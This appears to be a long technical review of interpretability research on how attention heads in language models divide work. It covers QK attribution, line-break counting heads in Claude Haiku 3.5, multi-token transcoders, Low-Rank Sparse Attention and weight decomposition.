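If the text mentioned Mary Sue without calling her an aunt, head 1 would still give "Sue" a score of 5, but head 2 would give it only 1. The heads attend to the same token in the original text for mostly different reasons, so their attention would differ on other texts.

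Kamath and colleagues tested a similar explanation by intervention. In a text where the second "Aunt" should lead to "Sally", they selected the heads that carried most of the information between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only where these heads' QK circuits read it. The model then predicted typical names for aunts instead of "Sally".

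They needed to change that many heads, they suspect, because heads in later layers start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A head may thus attend to a token only if another head has not already done so, and comparing ordinary attention patterns would not show this.

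QK attribution explains the score of one source token, but that token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. A pair of features that adds 4 to every source token's score makes a large contribution without changing the attention pattern. To explain why a head attends to "Sue" and not to "Sally", it makes more sense to break down the difference between their scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect contributions at every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues add that a head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B, and that looking at one pair of tokens at a time would miss this. The opposite rankings in Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model are rules of this kind.

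QK attribution also doesn't fully account for distance. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key vectors according to position after the head computes them from the residual stream, so part of the attention score depends on position rather than features. Two heads could have identical feature pairs and still attend most strongly at different distances, so QK attribution complements a comparison by offset but can't replace it.

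The method found an especially clear difference between heads when Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the text has "red" instead. Two groups of heads can attend from the colour to "banana". Yellow and banana together raise the attention score in the first group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lower it in the second, the discordance heads. Red and banana have the opposite effects. The concordance heads contribute to a feature for plausible properties, and the discordance heads contribute to one for statements that don't fit together.

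The concordance and discordance heads attend at the same offset and to the same source word. On a mixture of true and false statements, their average attention to "banana" could be equal. They differ in the condition under which they attend, and this difference affects the answer. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one at the destination token, which moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of one of these heads could also change the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. The same heads behaved similarly on sums, distinguishing 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

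It took larger interventions to change "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which must be right. If so, the heads do different jobs rather than duplicate each other, but so far this is only a possible explanation.

Luger and colleagues found a head that attends on a related condition. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's QK circuit reverses a similarity in the residual stream. A country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one), but −0.47 after the query and key weights.

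The same head also shows why source tokens can't always be grouped by word. In a text about Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", and QK attribution showed that the later head was responding to them. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who grouped source tokens by word would count this as attention to "a" and miss that the head was responding to a country that did not match.

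Conversely, a head may attend for the same reason through different pairs of features. The head that Luger and colleagues tentatively describe as copying relevant content uses separate features for multiple-choice answers and for sentiment labels. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. The head may therefore respond to them as the same thing, even though QK attributions would list them separately.

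### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed account of heads with different ranges concerns predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, a task that seems trivial to people. A language model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit, but its input is a sequence of numbered tokens that doesn't show the layout.

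Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The model's count starts with heads in the first layer that use the previous newline as a fixed reference point. Each head attends to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. How strongly it attends to the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The heads differ in how soon their attention shifts away from the newline and how many tokens the shift takes.

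As a simplified example of why different ranges help, suppose head A's attention to the newline falls steadily from 1 to 0 between the fourth and eighth tokens of a line, and head B's does the same between the eighth and sixteenth.

| Tokens since the newline | Head A's attention to it | Head B's attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

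Head A can't distinguish 8 tokens from 16, and head B can't distinguish 4 from 8. Together they distinguish all five cases.

The OV circuits convert lengths in tokens into lengths in characters. An average token has about four characters, so if a head usually attends to the newline for n tokens, it writes an estimate of about 4n characters while it does so. A head that no longer attends to the newline writes a higher estimate, adjusted for the length of the tokens it attends to. For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it supports counts of 5 to 20 characters and opposes counts of 30 to 80. After that, it supports a count of about 40 by default, or a lower count if the tokens are short and a higher one if they are long.

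This would be hard to see in an average mean offset. At the third token of a line, a head might attend only to the preceding newline. Later in the line, it might spread its attention equally over the current token and the seven before it. Its mean offset would rise only from 3 to 3.5, but its breadth would go from 1 to 8. The source type would also change, from a newline to ordinary words, and the head's estimate depends on that change.

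Each head in the first layer writes mostly along a single direction. The sum of their outputs follows a curve, and the position along that curve represents the character count. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 from five important heads in the first layer, and 0.97 from eleven heads in the first two layers, where 1 would be perfect. The heads in the second layer work in a similar way but can also refine the first layer's estimate.

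### Comparing the count with the line width

A separate set of features at each newline represents the width of the line that just ended. Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. They attend from the current token to the previous newline when the end of the line is a certain number of characters away.

This depends on the curved representation. If the model stored both the count and the width as single numbers, a QK circuit could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. On a curve, the circuit can rotate one quantity relative to the other. As a simplification, represent a count of $i$ by the point at angle $\alpha i$ on a circle, and a width of $k$ by the point at angle $\alpha k$. If the head rotates the count by $5\alpha$ before comparing the two, the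 score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(\alpha\,(k-i-5)\big)$$

The score is highest when $k-i=5$, which means that five characters remain, regardless of the width. (It would peak again after a full turn of the circle, but a small enough $\alpha$ puts that beyond the range of possible counts.)

The weights of a real boundary head match this description. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two are equal, but their cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity peaks close to 1, where the count is slightly lower than the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

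The model has several boundary heads in one layer. Each has a different rotation, so they respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, though their ranges overlap. Gurnee and colleagues studied three of them, and the table lists where each one's output changes most.

| Boundary head | Characters remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

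Head 0 alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. This is partly because the OV circuit copies fixed content while the head attends to one particular newline, so only the attention weight varies. The head's output therefore moves along nearly the same line, and two situations with the same attention weight give nearly the same output.

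Suppose head 0 puts 0.6 of its attention on the newline whether 5 or 17 characters remain, while head 1 puts 0.1 on it when 5 remain and 0.8 when 17 remain. If the heads write along perpendicular directions, the sums are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.8), which a later layer can easily tell apart. If they wrote along the same direction, the first sum would be 0.7, and so would the sum for attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the output of each boundary head is almost one-dimensional, but their sum follows a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

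The usual measures would probably make these heads look like copies. They attend from the same tokens to the same newline, so their offsets are identical and their breadth over newlines is 1. The difference appears only if one sorts the destination tokens by the number of characters remaining, which requires knowing that this quantity matters. Gurnee and colleagues found it through features, after first making little progress on the mechanism by testing the model for quantities they had chosen themselves.

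Their interventions confirm that the model uses the combined estimate. Removing the two-dimensional space that represents the remaining characters greatly increased the loss where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere. In a prompt where the next word was "aluminum", replacing the estimate with the average for other numbers of remaining characters changed how likely the model was to break the line. These experiments changed the combined representation, so they do not show how much worse the model would perform without a particular head. That is uncertain because the model has boundary heads in several layers, usually in sets of about three with similar relative rotations.

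### Tests on open models

Claude Haiku 3.5 is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on the same heads. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of it on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

Most of the newer models could do the task. The Gemma 2 models predicted between 71.1 and 78.1 per cent of the newlines correctly, and the Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion parameters upwards predicted between 60.7 and 67.8 per cent. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12.3 to 19.7 per cent. Pythia-410m reached 63.8 per cent although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, so size was not the main reason. T-Tech suspects that differences in the training data caused the gap.

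T-Tech also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline. The best $R^2$ was 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.852 for Qwen3-8B and 0.791 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.363 for GPT-2. A similar probe on Claude Haiku 3.5 had reached 0.985 after the second layer, whereas the best layer in each open model came after the second. In the stronger models, the average representations formed smooth curves in order of position.

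This supports the claim that other models represent the count similarly, but T-Tech did not examine which heads build the count or compare it with the line width. T-Tech also used a single width of 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, and a probe for the count might be detecting the number remaining instead. That could be one reason why the best layers came later than in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the comparison with the line width follows the counting. Testing several widths would separate the two quantities.

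Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four related tasks in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B: tracking bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found one-dimensional curves for quantities that a model can work out locally from a token's identity, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations for tasks that required combining information from several positions. The rotation also depended on the architecture, with an effect 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B. Counting the characters in a line also combines information from several positions but produces a clean curve in Claude Haiku 3.5, so the need to combine positions can't fully explain the messier results.

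The evidence about the heads themselves comes from one model. Gurnee and colleagues have published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. These graphs could be a starting point for finding counting and boundary heads in models that anyone can inspect.

### The same heads on other kinds of text

A study of wrapped prose can show only what a head does there. Luger and colleagues returned to one of the heads that measure line width and examined it on a broad sample of text. This head, described in the first section, also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1.

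The three behaviours have very different offsets. The parts of a word or a year are usually adjacent, while the previous newline is a whole line back. On wrapped prose alone, the head would look like a long-range head that attends to newlines. If on ordinary text it attended one token back 90% of the time and 15 tokens back the other 10%, its mean offset would be 2.4, which matches none of its behaviours. Another head that shared only the newline behaviour would look like a duplicate on wrapped prose and like an entirely different head on historical dates.

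The separate clusters mentioned in the first section appear in the head's query, key and output activations. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a way to generate hypotheses, because a difference that is easy to see in the activations may have no effect on attention. A stronger test would be to construct three heads, each with one of the behaviours, that together reproduce the original head. They have not yet done this.

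A description of a behaviour can be correct but too broad. QK attribution on individual examples paired a feature for the leading 1 with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head covers every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then tried different years in the same prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. The attention patterns and attributions had not shown this limit.

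A head's behaviour on other text can also explain its mistakes on the original task. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting from "@@" instead of a newline. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, the heads divided their attention between the newline and the symbol, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

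In all, they tried 180 two-character insertions. Most reduced the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, including "@@", had a much larger effect, and most of those appeared to be related to code or separators. The effect on the prediction correlated with how much attention the insertion drew from the counting heads.

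## Replacement layers whose units can use several heads

Comparing heads by distance or condition treats each head as a unit. Another approach is to train a replacement for the whole attention layer, made of many simple units that need not correspond to heads, and then determine how many of the original heads each unit uses. Researchers already replace MLP layers with trained substitutes. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses a kind of transcoder, a network that resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input.

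A replacement for an attention layer also has to move information between tokens, so it needs attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to learn new patterns by training a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same outputs. Some of its heads implemented recognisable skip-trigrams or appeared to perform induction, but the results were still messy, most likely because of the training set-up. They then built a simpler replacement that reuses the model's own patterns.

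### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder receives the residual stream at every token of a text and predicts what the attention layer adds to it. Each of its features works in three steps. In the first, an encoder reads each source token's vector $x_s$ along a learned direction $e_i$ and sets negative results to zero, much as an SAE does:

$$a_i(s)=\text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x_s+b_i)$$

In the second step, the feature moves these activations to other tokens. Its head loading vector $\lambda_i$ holds one number per head, plus a number $\lambda_i^0$ for an extra pattern that always attends to the current token. These numbers mix the attention patterns that the model itself produced on the text:

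$$P_i(t,s)=\lambda_i^0\,[s=t]+\sum_h\lambda_i^h\,A^h(t,s)$$

Finally, a decoder adds up what arrives at the destination token and writes it along a single direction $d_i$. The predicted output is the sum over all features:

$$\hat y(t)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_s P_i(t,s)\,a_i(s)\Big)\,d_i$$

In the first section's passage with two occurrences of "Which", head 1 had a reading of 2 along the question feature and head 2 had a reading of 3. A single transcoder feature can reproduce their joint contribution if its encoder gives each "Which" an activation of 1 and its loadings are 2 and 3.

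| | Nearer "Which" | Farther "Which" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, loading times attention | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Head 2, loading times attention | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Mixed pattern | 1.45 | 0.65 |

The total is 2.1, the sum of the two heads' contributions of 1.2 and 0.9. The loadings are the same for every text, but heads' contributions to an SAE feature have to be measured on each text.

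Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. As in an SAE, a penalty on activations keeps the number of active features low. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern.

Loadings can be negative, and a common type of feature attends to the current token and subtracts the previous one. If the encoder is active at strength 1 on the third, fourth and fifth tokens of a text, such a feature gives 1 at the third token, 0 at the next two and −1 at the sixth, so it marks where a property starts and stops. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that these features resemble edge detectors, but are unsure what they are for.

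Since real attention weights cannot be negative, the model could perform this subtraction only if one head attended to the previous token and wrote the opposite of what the current token contributes to the output. The head's OV circuit would show whether it does. Examining OV circuits would also help to check any loading vector, because the loadings imply how strongly each head should write the feature's direction when it reads the source property.

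### Restricting each feature to one head

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version that keeps only one loading per feature. At equal error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse on inspection, because they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the feature's usual pattern. This test would be impossible with a separate encoder for each head, as in Liu and colleagues' transcoder.

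Jermyn and colleagues say the result made them moderately more confident that attention superposition occurs. They ask readers to treat all their findings as preliminary, like experiments a colleague presents for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

A one-head feature is a feature whose loadings on all other heads are zero, so the unrestricted version can fit at least as well if training succeeds. The informative results are therefore the size of the gap in fit and the loss of readability. Some of the gap might come from training, because choosing a single head for each feature is harder to optimise than adjusting all the loadings gradually.

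To see which relations between heads would produce a gap, suppose two heads read the same property of a source token. The table shows how many features a transcoder needs to reproduce exactly what they move.

| The heads' attention patterns | What they write | Features with free loadings | Features with one head each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same direction | 1 | 1 |
| Identical | Different directions | 1 | 1 |
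| Different | Same direction | 1 | 2 |
| Different | Different directions | 2 | 2 |

Exact copies produce no gap, because a one-head feature can use either head at double strength. The gap comes from heads that write the same thing but attend differently. A gap therefore rules out a layer in which all sharing is duplication, which a list of contributing heads cannot do. But the third row of the table includes heads with clear roles, such as one that covers nearby occurrences of "Which" and another that covers distant ones. Real features fit only approximately, so the table can help interpret the result but can't be used to calculate how many heads share a feature.

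Free loadings might also combine heads that work independently, which is a more serious objection. Suppose head 1 attends to "Which" from both questions and dates and writes $d_1$, while head 2 attends to it only from dates and writes $d_2$. A transcoder can describe the layer with one feature per head. It can also describe it with two features that mix the heads. Feature A uses head 1's pattern minus head 2's and writes $d_1$, and feature B uses head 2's pattern and writes $d_1+d_2$.

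| Destination | Head 1's attention | Head 2's attention | Feature A | Feature B | Output in either description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.5\,d_1$ |
| Date | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $0.5\,d_1+0.5\,d_2$ |

Both descriptions are exact. A researcher might well find the second more readable, because only one feature contributes at each destination and feature A has a tidy pattern that neither head has. But feature A uses two heads only because the transcoder subtracts one from the other, which nothing in the original layer does.

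The reduced readability of one-head features is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Jermyn and colleagues take the gap seriously mainly because the transcoder mixes attention patterns exactly as their January 2024 toy model does, so its success indirectly supports the hypothesis behind that model. This argument would be more convincing with a control, such as a constructed layer whose heads are known to work independently. If free loadings still halved the number of active features in that layer, the gap in the real model would be little evidence of sharing.

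Luger and colleagues describe the general concern as mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a replacement reaches its output in the same way as the model. They expect the right units to resemble attention heads and consider arbitrary decompositions riskier. For MLP layers, they assume a transcoder can be faithful because it has the same architecture as the layer it replaces, but acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails.

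*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features in MLP layers are essentially single neurons. On a prompt where the model predicts "red", however, two features each combined a few neurons, and each picked out an interpretable part of the same polysemantic neuron's activations. The researchers count this as weak evidence for superposition. Features with mixed loadings across heads could likewise separate the jobs of one polysemantic head, with the other heads mainly narrowing down when each feature is active.

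Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether ordinary SAE features would work as well as features trained to describe movement. They trained an encoder purely as an SAE and passed its activations through a one-head decoder. These features were much harder to interpret than those of the one-head transcoder and fitted about as well or worse, except when very few features were active. So what a head moves seems to depend on where it moves it, which favours units that learn both together.

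### Features with the same loadings

Many features have nearly identical loading vectors. Induction features rely mainly on heads already known for induction, and several often share almost the same loadings. Jermyn and colleagues found other groups of features that track position in a sentence or clause, predict delimiters, or perform induction in code.

Features with the same loadings move information along the same mixed pattern, so they can differ only in what they read and write. Together they may represent a single behaviour, which the transcoder has to split because each feature writes only one direction. For example, it would need many features to represent a head that copies any word it attends to.

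Jermyn and colleagues grouped the loading vectors to test whether attention behaviours come in two distinct types. A skip-trigram needs only one output direction, while general copying needs many, so they expected many small groups and a few large ones. They used a standard clustering method and varied the number of groups by many orders of magnitude. The group sizes always followed a smooth power law, which suggests a continuum from narrow behaviours to broad ones.

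The size of a group is only a rough measure of how many directions a behaviour uses. All features that rely on one head alone have proportional loadings, even if that head does several unrelated jobs. For example, the line-width head's features for years and for split words in Claude Haiku 3.5 could fall into the same group.

### Value vectors from two layers

Features may also span heads in different layers. Jermyn and colleagues studied this by training SAEs on the heads' value vectors, before any attention weights apply. They chose layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these contained the clearest induction heads. One SAE covered layer 4's heads, another covered layer 10's, and a third covered both. At equal error, the joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

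They regard this as significant evidence of attention representations that span layers. However, one would also expect a factor of two if both layers merely read the same information. If the residual stream carries a feature for "dog" from layer 4 to layer 10, two separate SAEs each use an active feature for it, while a joint SAE needs only one. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that SAEs in general may relearn a persistent feature at every layer.

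Value vectors also contain no information about attention patterns. Two heads that read "dog" could send that information to different tokens for different purposes and still share an entry in the joint SAE. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for shared content across layers than for shared behaviours.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues managed to train a substitute that learns its own attention patterns, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa. It consists of thousands of units per layer, each of which is a small attention head with a one-dimensional output. Unit $i$ reads a single number $v_i\cdot x_s$ from each source token and averages these numbers with its attention weights:

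$$z_i(t)=\sum_{s\le t}A^{g(i)}(t,s)\,(v_i\cdot x_s)$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group to which the unit belongs, since all the units in a group share one QK circuit and therefore one attention pattern. At each destination token, only the $K$ units with the largest activations write to the output, each along its own direction $w_i$:

$$\hat y(t)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K}z_i(t)\,w_i$$

He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two language models.

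| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |

Units share QK circuits because giving each unit its own full-sized circuit would have taken too many parameters. Performance fell sharply when the circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, even though a unit that depends on one simple condition should need only a small circuit. It also fell when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads.

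Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of Lorsa and the original layer. This objective does not use the original heads' separate outputs, so it does not directly reward a unit for using several heads or for staying within one. This makes Lorsa a fairly neutral way to look for features shared between heads, at least when its weights start at random values.

The units are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. He et al. had GPT-4o describe units of Pythia-160M and then predict, from the descriptions alone, where the units would be active or attend. In 24 comparisons with SAE features, Lorsa did significantly better in six and worse in three. Some units perform narrow forms of induction, such as for surnames, abbreviations or Italian text. The 2026 conference version adds subtoken induction heads, which work on characters instead of whole tokens.

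Even when units are readable, it can take several of them to identify a value. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from about 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so later layers would have to combine the units to identify it, just as they combine boundary heads to find the distance to the end of a line.

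### Tracing the units back to heads

To find out which heads a unit replaces, He and colleagues express each original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa units' outputs. The weight on a unit is the head's contribution to that unit. Since the heads together produce nearly the same output as the units together, the contributions to each unit add up to about 1.

For example, suppose one unit writes (2, 0) and another writes (1, 1), while the original heads write (2, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Both pairs sum to (3, 1).

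| | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Head 1's output is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (2, 0.5). Measuring each head's output along unit 1 separately would instead give 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, because the units' directions overlap. The oblique projection used here avoids counting the overlap twice.

He et al. averaged the contributions over more than a million tokens, then found the fewest heads needed to account for over 90 per cent of a unit.

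| Original heads needed | Share of units in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| One | about a half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

By this measure, about half of the units span several heads, whereas the paper's main text gives a quarter. The discrepancy may be a mistake, since a quarter of the units need exactly two heads and another quarter need three or more. The figure also depends on the threshold. A unit that gets 85 per cent from one head and 15 per cent from another spans two heads at a threshold of 90 per cent, but only one at 80 per cent. If contributions can be negative, the measure can also count too few heads. A head that contributes 130 per cent passes the threshold alone, even if a second head cancels part of that by contributing −30 per cent.

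The projection compares only outputs, so it might attribute a unit that attends to "Which" to a head that wrote a similar direction after attending to another word. Comparing the attention patterns of the unit and the head would be a useful further check.

One unit in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction specifically for "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to it. Both heads perform induction, but He and colleagues measured a much larger effect on induction in general for head 5.0 (4.00, against 0.62 for head 5.7), so the equal split for "you" is not typical of the two heads. It could mean that head 5.7 has a particular role with certain words or contexts. To find out, one would have to compare when each head attends to "you", as Kissane and colleagues did for the two induction heads of GPT-2 Small.

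### Later versions of Lorsa

Most of the first Lorsa units were inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) links such problems to attention outputs that occupy relatively few dimensions. It proposes dividing the units among the original heads and initializing each unit within the directions that its head uses. The developers' documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, now strongly recommends initializing both the QK circuits and the outputs from the model's own attention weights. Its example for the language model Qwen3-1.7B has 65,536 units but only 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 units share each attention pattern.

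Starting every unit as part of one head is sensible for training but makes the units less neutral as evidence. Many may stay in one head because training did not push them to change, so a lower share of units spanning several heads would partly reflect the starting point. A unit that comes to depend on several heads despite this start would be more persuasive evidence than one that began at random.

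*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently features responded to the same thing. Lorsa units averaged 3.73, compared with 4.15 for transcoder features and 2.05 for the model's own MLP neurons. The players saw where the Lorsa units were active but not which squares they took information from, which may have lowered the Lorsa score.

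Chess has exact rules, so Lin and colleagues could test their descriptions of units automatically. A unit in layer 7 and another in layer 8 both seem to mark squares that the player's own bishop can reach. This description fitted 86.3 per cent of the squares where the layer 7 unit was active and 98.7 per cent of those where the layer 8 unit was active. In a position where the best move relies on a bishop, Lin and colleagues describe the transfer of information about the squares it controls as superposition across layers. The units' similar descriptions are compatible with that, but the layer 8 unit might also repeat or refine what the layer 7 unit computes. Altering one unit and measuring whether the other still carries the information would help to distinguish these possibilities.

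### Behaviours that need many output directions

Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa both give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues object that this breaks up behaviours such as copying and succession (continuing "Monday" with "Tuesday", or 1 with 2), which may be easier to understand whole. For example, three separate Lorsa units in layer 6 of Pythia-160M have the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses".

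Luger and colleagues accept that one-dimensional outputs can in principle separate the jobs of a polysemantic head, and can also combine the contributions of several heads that write a feature along one direction. But they doubt that one-dimensional pieces can describe every head well, particularly when the QK circuit is also one-dimensional. They think most attention features may need two to six dimensions, and some may need nearly as many as a whole head has.

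He et al. chose one dimension so that each unit would write only one or a few features. They argue for treating the members of a group as separate units because the members often have related but distinct functions, and some groups have no clear theme. Jermyn et al. think it would be worth training transcoders whose features have various numbers of dimensions, even though they found no preferred number.

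Splitting a behaviour into several units also distorts any count of how many units use several heads. Suppose a layer has one copying behaviour that two heads share and ten narrow behaviours that each belong to one head. If a replacement layer splits the copying into 90 units, 90 per cent of its 100 units span two heads, but only one of the eleven behaviours does. The share of about half in Pythia-160M is likewise a share of units, not of behaviours.

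The replacement layer that Jermyn and colleagues gave up on had a possible remedy. They penalised each head by

$$(N_{QK}\,N_{OV})^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

where $N$ is the nuclear norm, which roughly measures how many directions a circuit uses and how strongly. To see the effect, count every direction as 1 and set $\beta$ to 0.75. Three unrelated skip-trigrams in one head use three directions in each circuit and cost $9^{0.75}$, or about 5.2. In separate heads they cost only 3, so the penalty favours splitting them.

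A copying behaviour might instead have three matching conditions and three output directions, with every output depending on all three conditions. The penalty for one head is again 5.2. Splitting the output directions among three heads would raise the total to $3\times3^{0.75}$, or about 6.8, because each head would need all three conditions. The same penalty therefore favours keeping the copying in one head. Jermyn and colleagues found early signs that this approach worked but could not resolve the training difficulties.

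### Why the units attend where they do

Like attribution by source token, multi-token transcoders take the model's attention patterns as given and do not explain them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes the same gap in replacement models that change only the MLP layers and freeze attention. This gap matters most when the attention pattern determines the model's answer. Jermyn and colleagues point out that when a model answers a multiple-choice question by copying from one option, the interesting work is choosing which option to attend to.

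They consider this the main remaining problem. Their proposed solution, QK diagonalization, also learns units that can use several heads. Separate encoders turn a head's query and key vectors into numbered features, and each query feature interacts only with the key feature that has the same number. The sum of these interactions, after a softmax, should reproduce the head's attention pattern. In some versions, one feature can contribute to the patterns of several heads, with a learned weight for each.

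The first results were mixed. With one-dimensional features, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to match the patterns closely while keeping few features active. About 1,000 induction features made nearly all of the contribution, however many others were added. When features could affect several heads with either sign, the others mostly cancelled each other out. They would count as shared between heads despite contributing almost nothing, which again shows that a unit's use of several heads can come from the training method.

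He and colleagues can inspect Lorsa's own QK circuits. To test whether these merely copy the original ones, they compared three versions of Lorsa on Pythia-160M. Lorsa left 11.3 per cent of the variance unexplained when its QK circuits started at random, 11.2 per cent when they started from the original heads and could change, and 12.4 per cent when the original circuits stayed fixed. The researchers conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK circuits do not contain.

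The small difference can also be taken as evidence that limiting each unit to one head does little harm. With fixed circuits, each unit presumably has to use the attention pattern of a single original head, much like a feature in the one-head transcoder, yet the unexplained variance rose by only about one percentage point. That increase seems modest next to the two to four times as many active features that Jermyn and colleagues reported. But the two results are hard to compare, because a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features needed to reach the same error.

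Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, an online tool for Qwen3-1.7B, uses OpenMOSS's replacement layers for both attention and MLPs. For each Lorsa unit, it lists the contributing source tokens and the pairs of query and key features that most affect the unit's attention. This resembles the QK attribution of Kamath and colleagues, but it explains a unit of the replacement layer. If Lorsa has learned a new attention pattern, the explanation applies to the original model only if the original heads attend to the same token for the same reason. Removing the listed features from the original heads' inputs would test this directly.

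## Decomposing the weights across heads

A replacement layer may reach the right output by different steps from the original layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the model's own weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, and a piece in an attention layer can extend over several heads. They applied it to a 67-million-parameter language model they had trained, which has four layers of six heads each.

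### Removing pieces in any combination

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It reads a single number from its input along one direction $v_c$ and writes that multiple of another direction $u_c$:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^\top$$

A leftover matrix holds whatever the pieces miss, so the pieces and the leftover always add up to the original weights. Training keeps this leftover small. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable), and training pushes these estimates down. An extra penalty on frequently needed pieces helps split those that serve unrelated purposes.

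VPD counts pieces as removable only if the model keeps its predictions when any selection of them is removed, wholly or partly. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only the second raises the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as necessary. There are too many possible selections to test them all, so training uses random selections and selections that an optimiser chooses to damage the predictions as much as possible.

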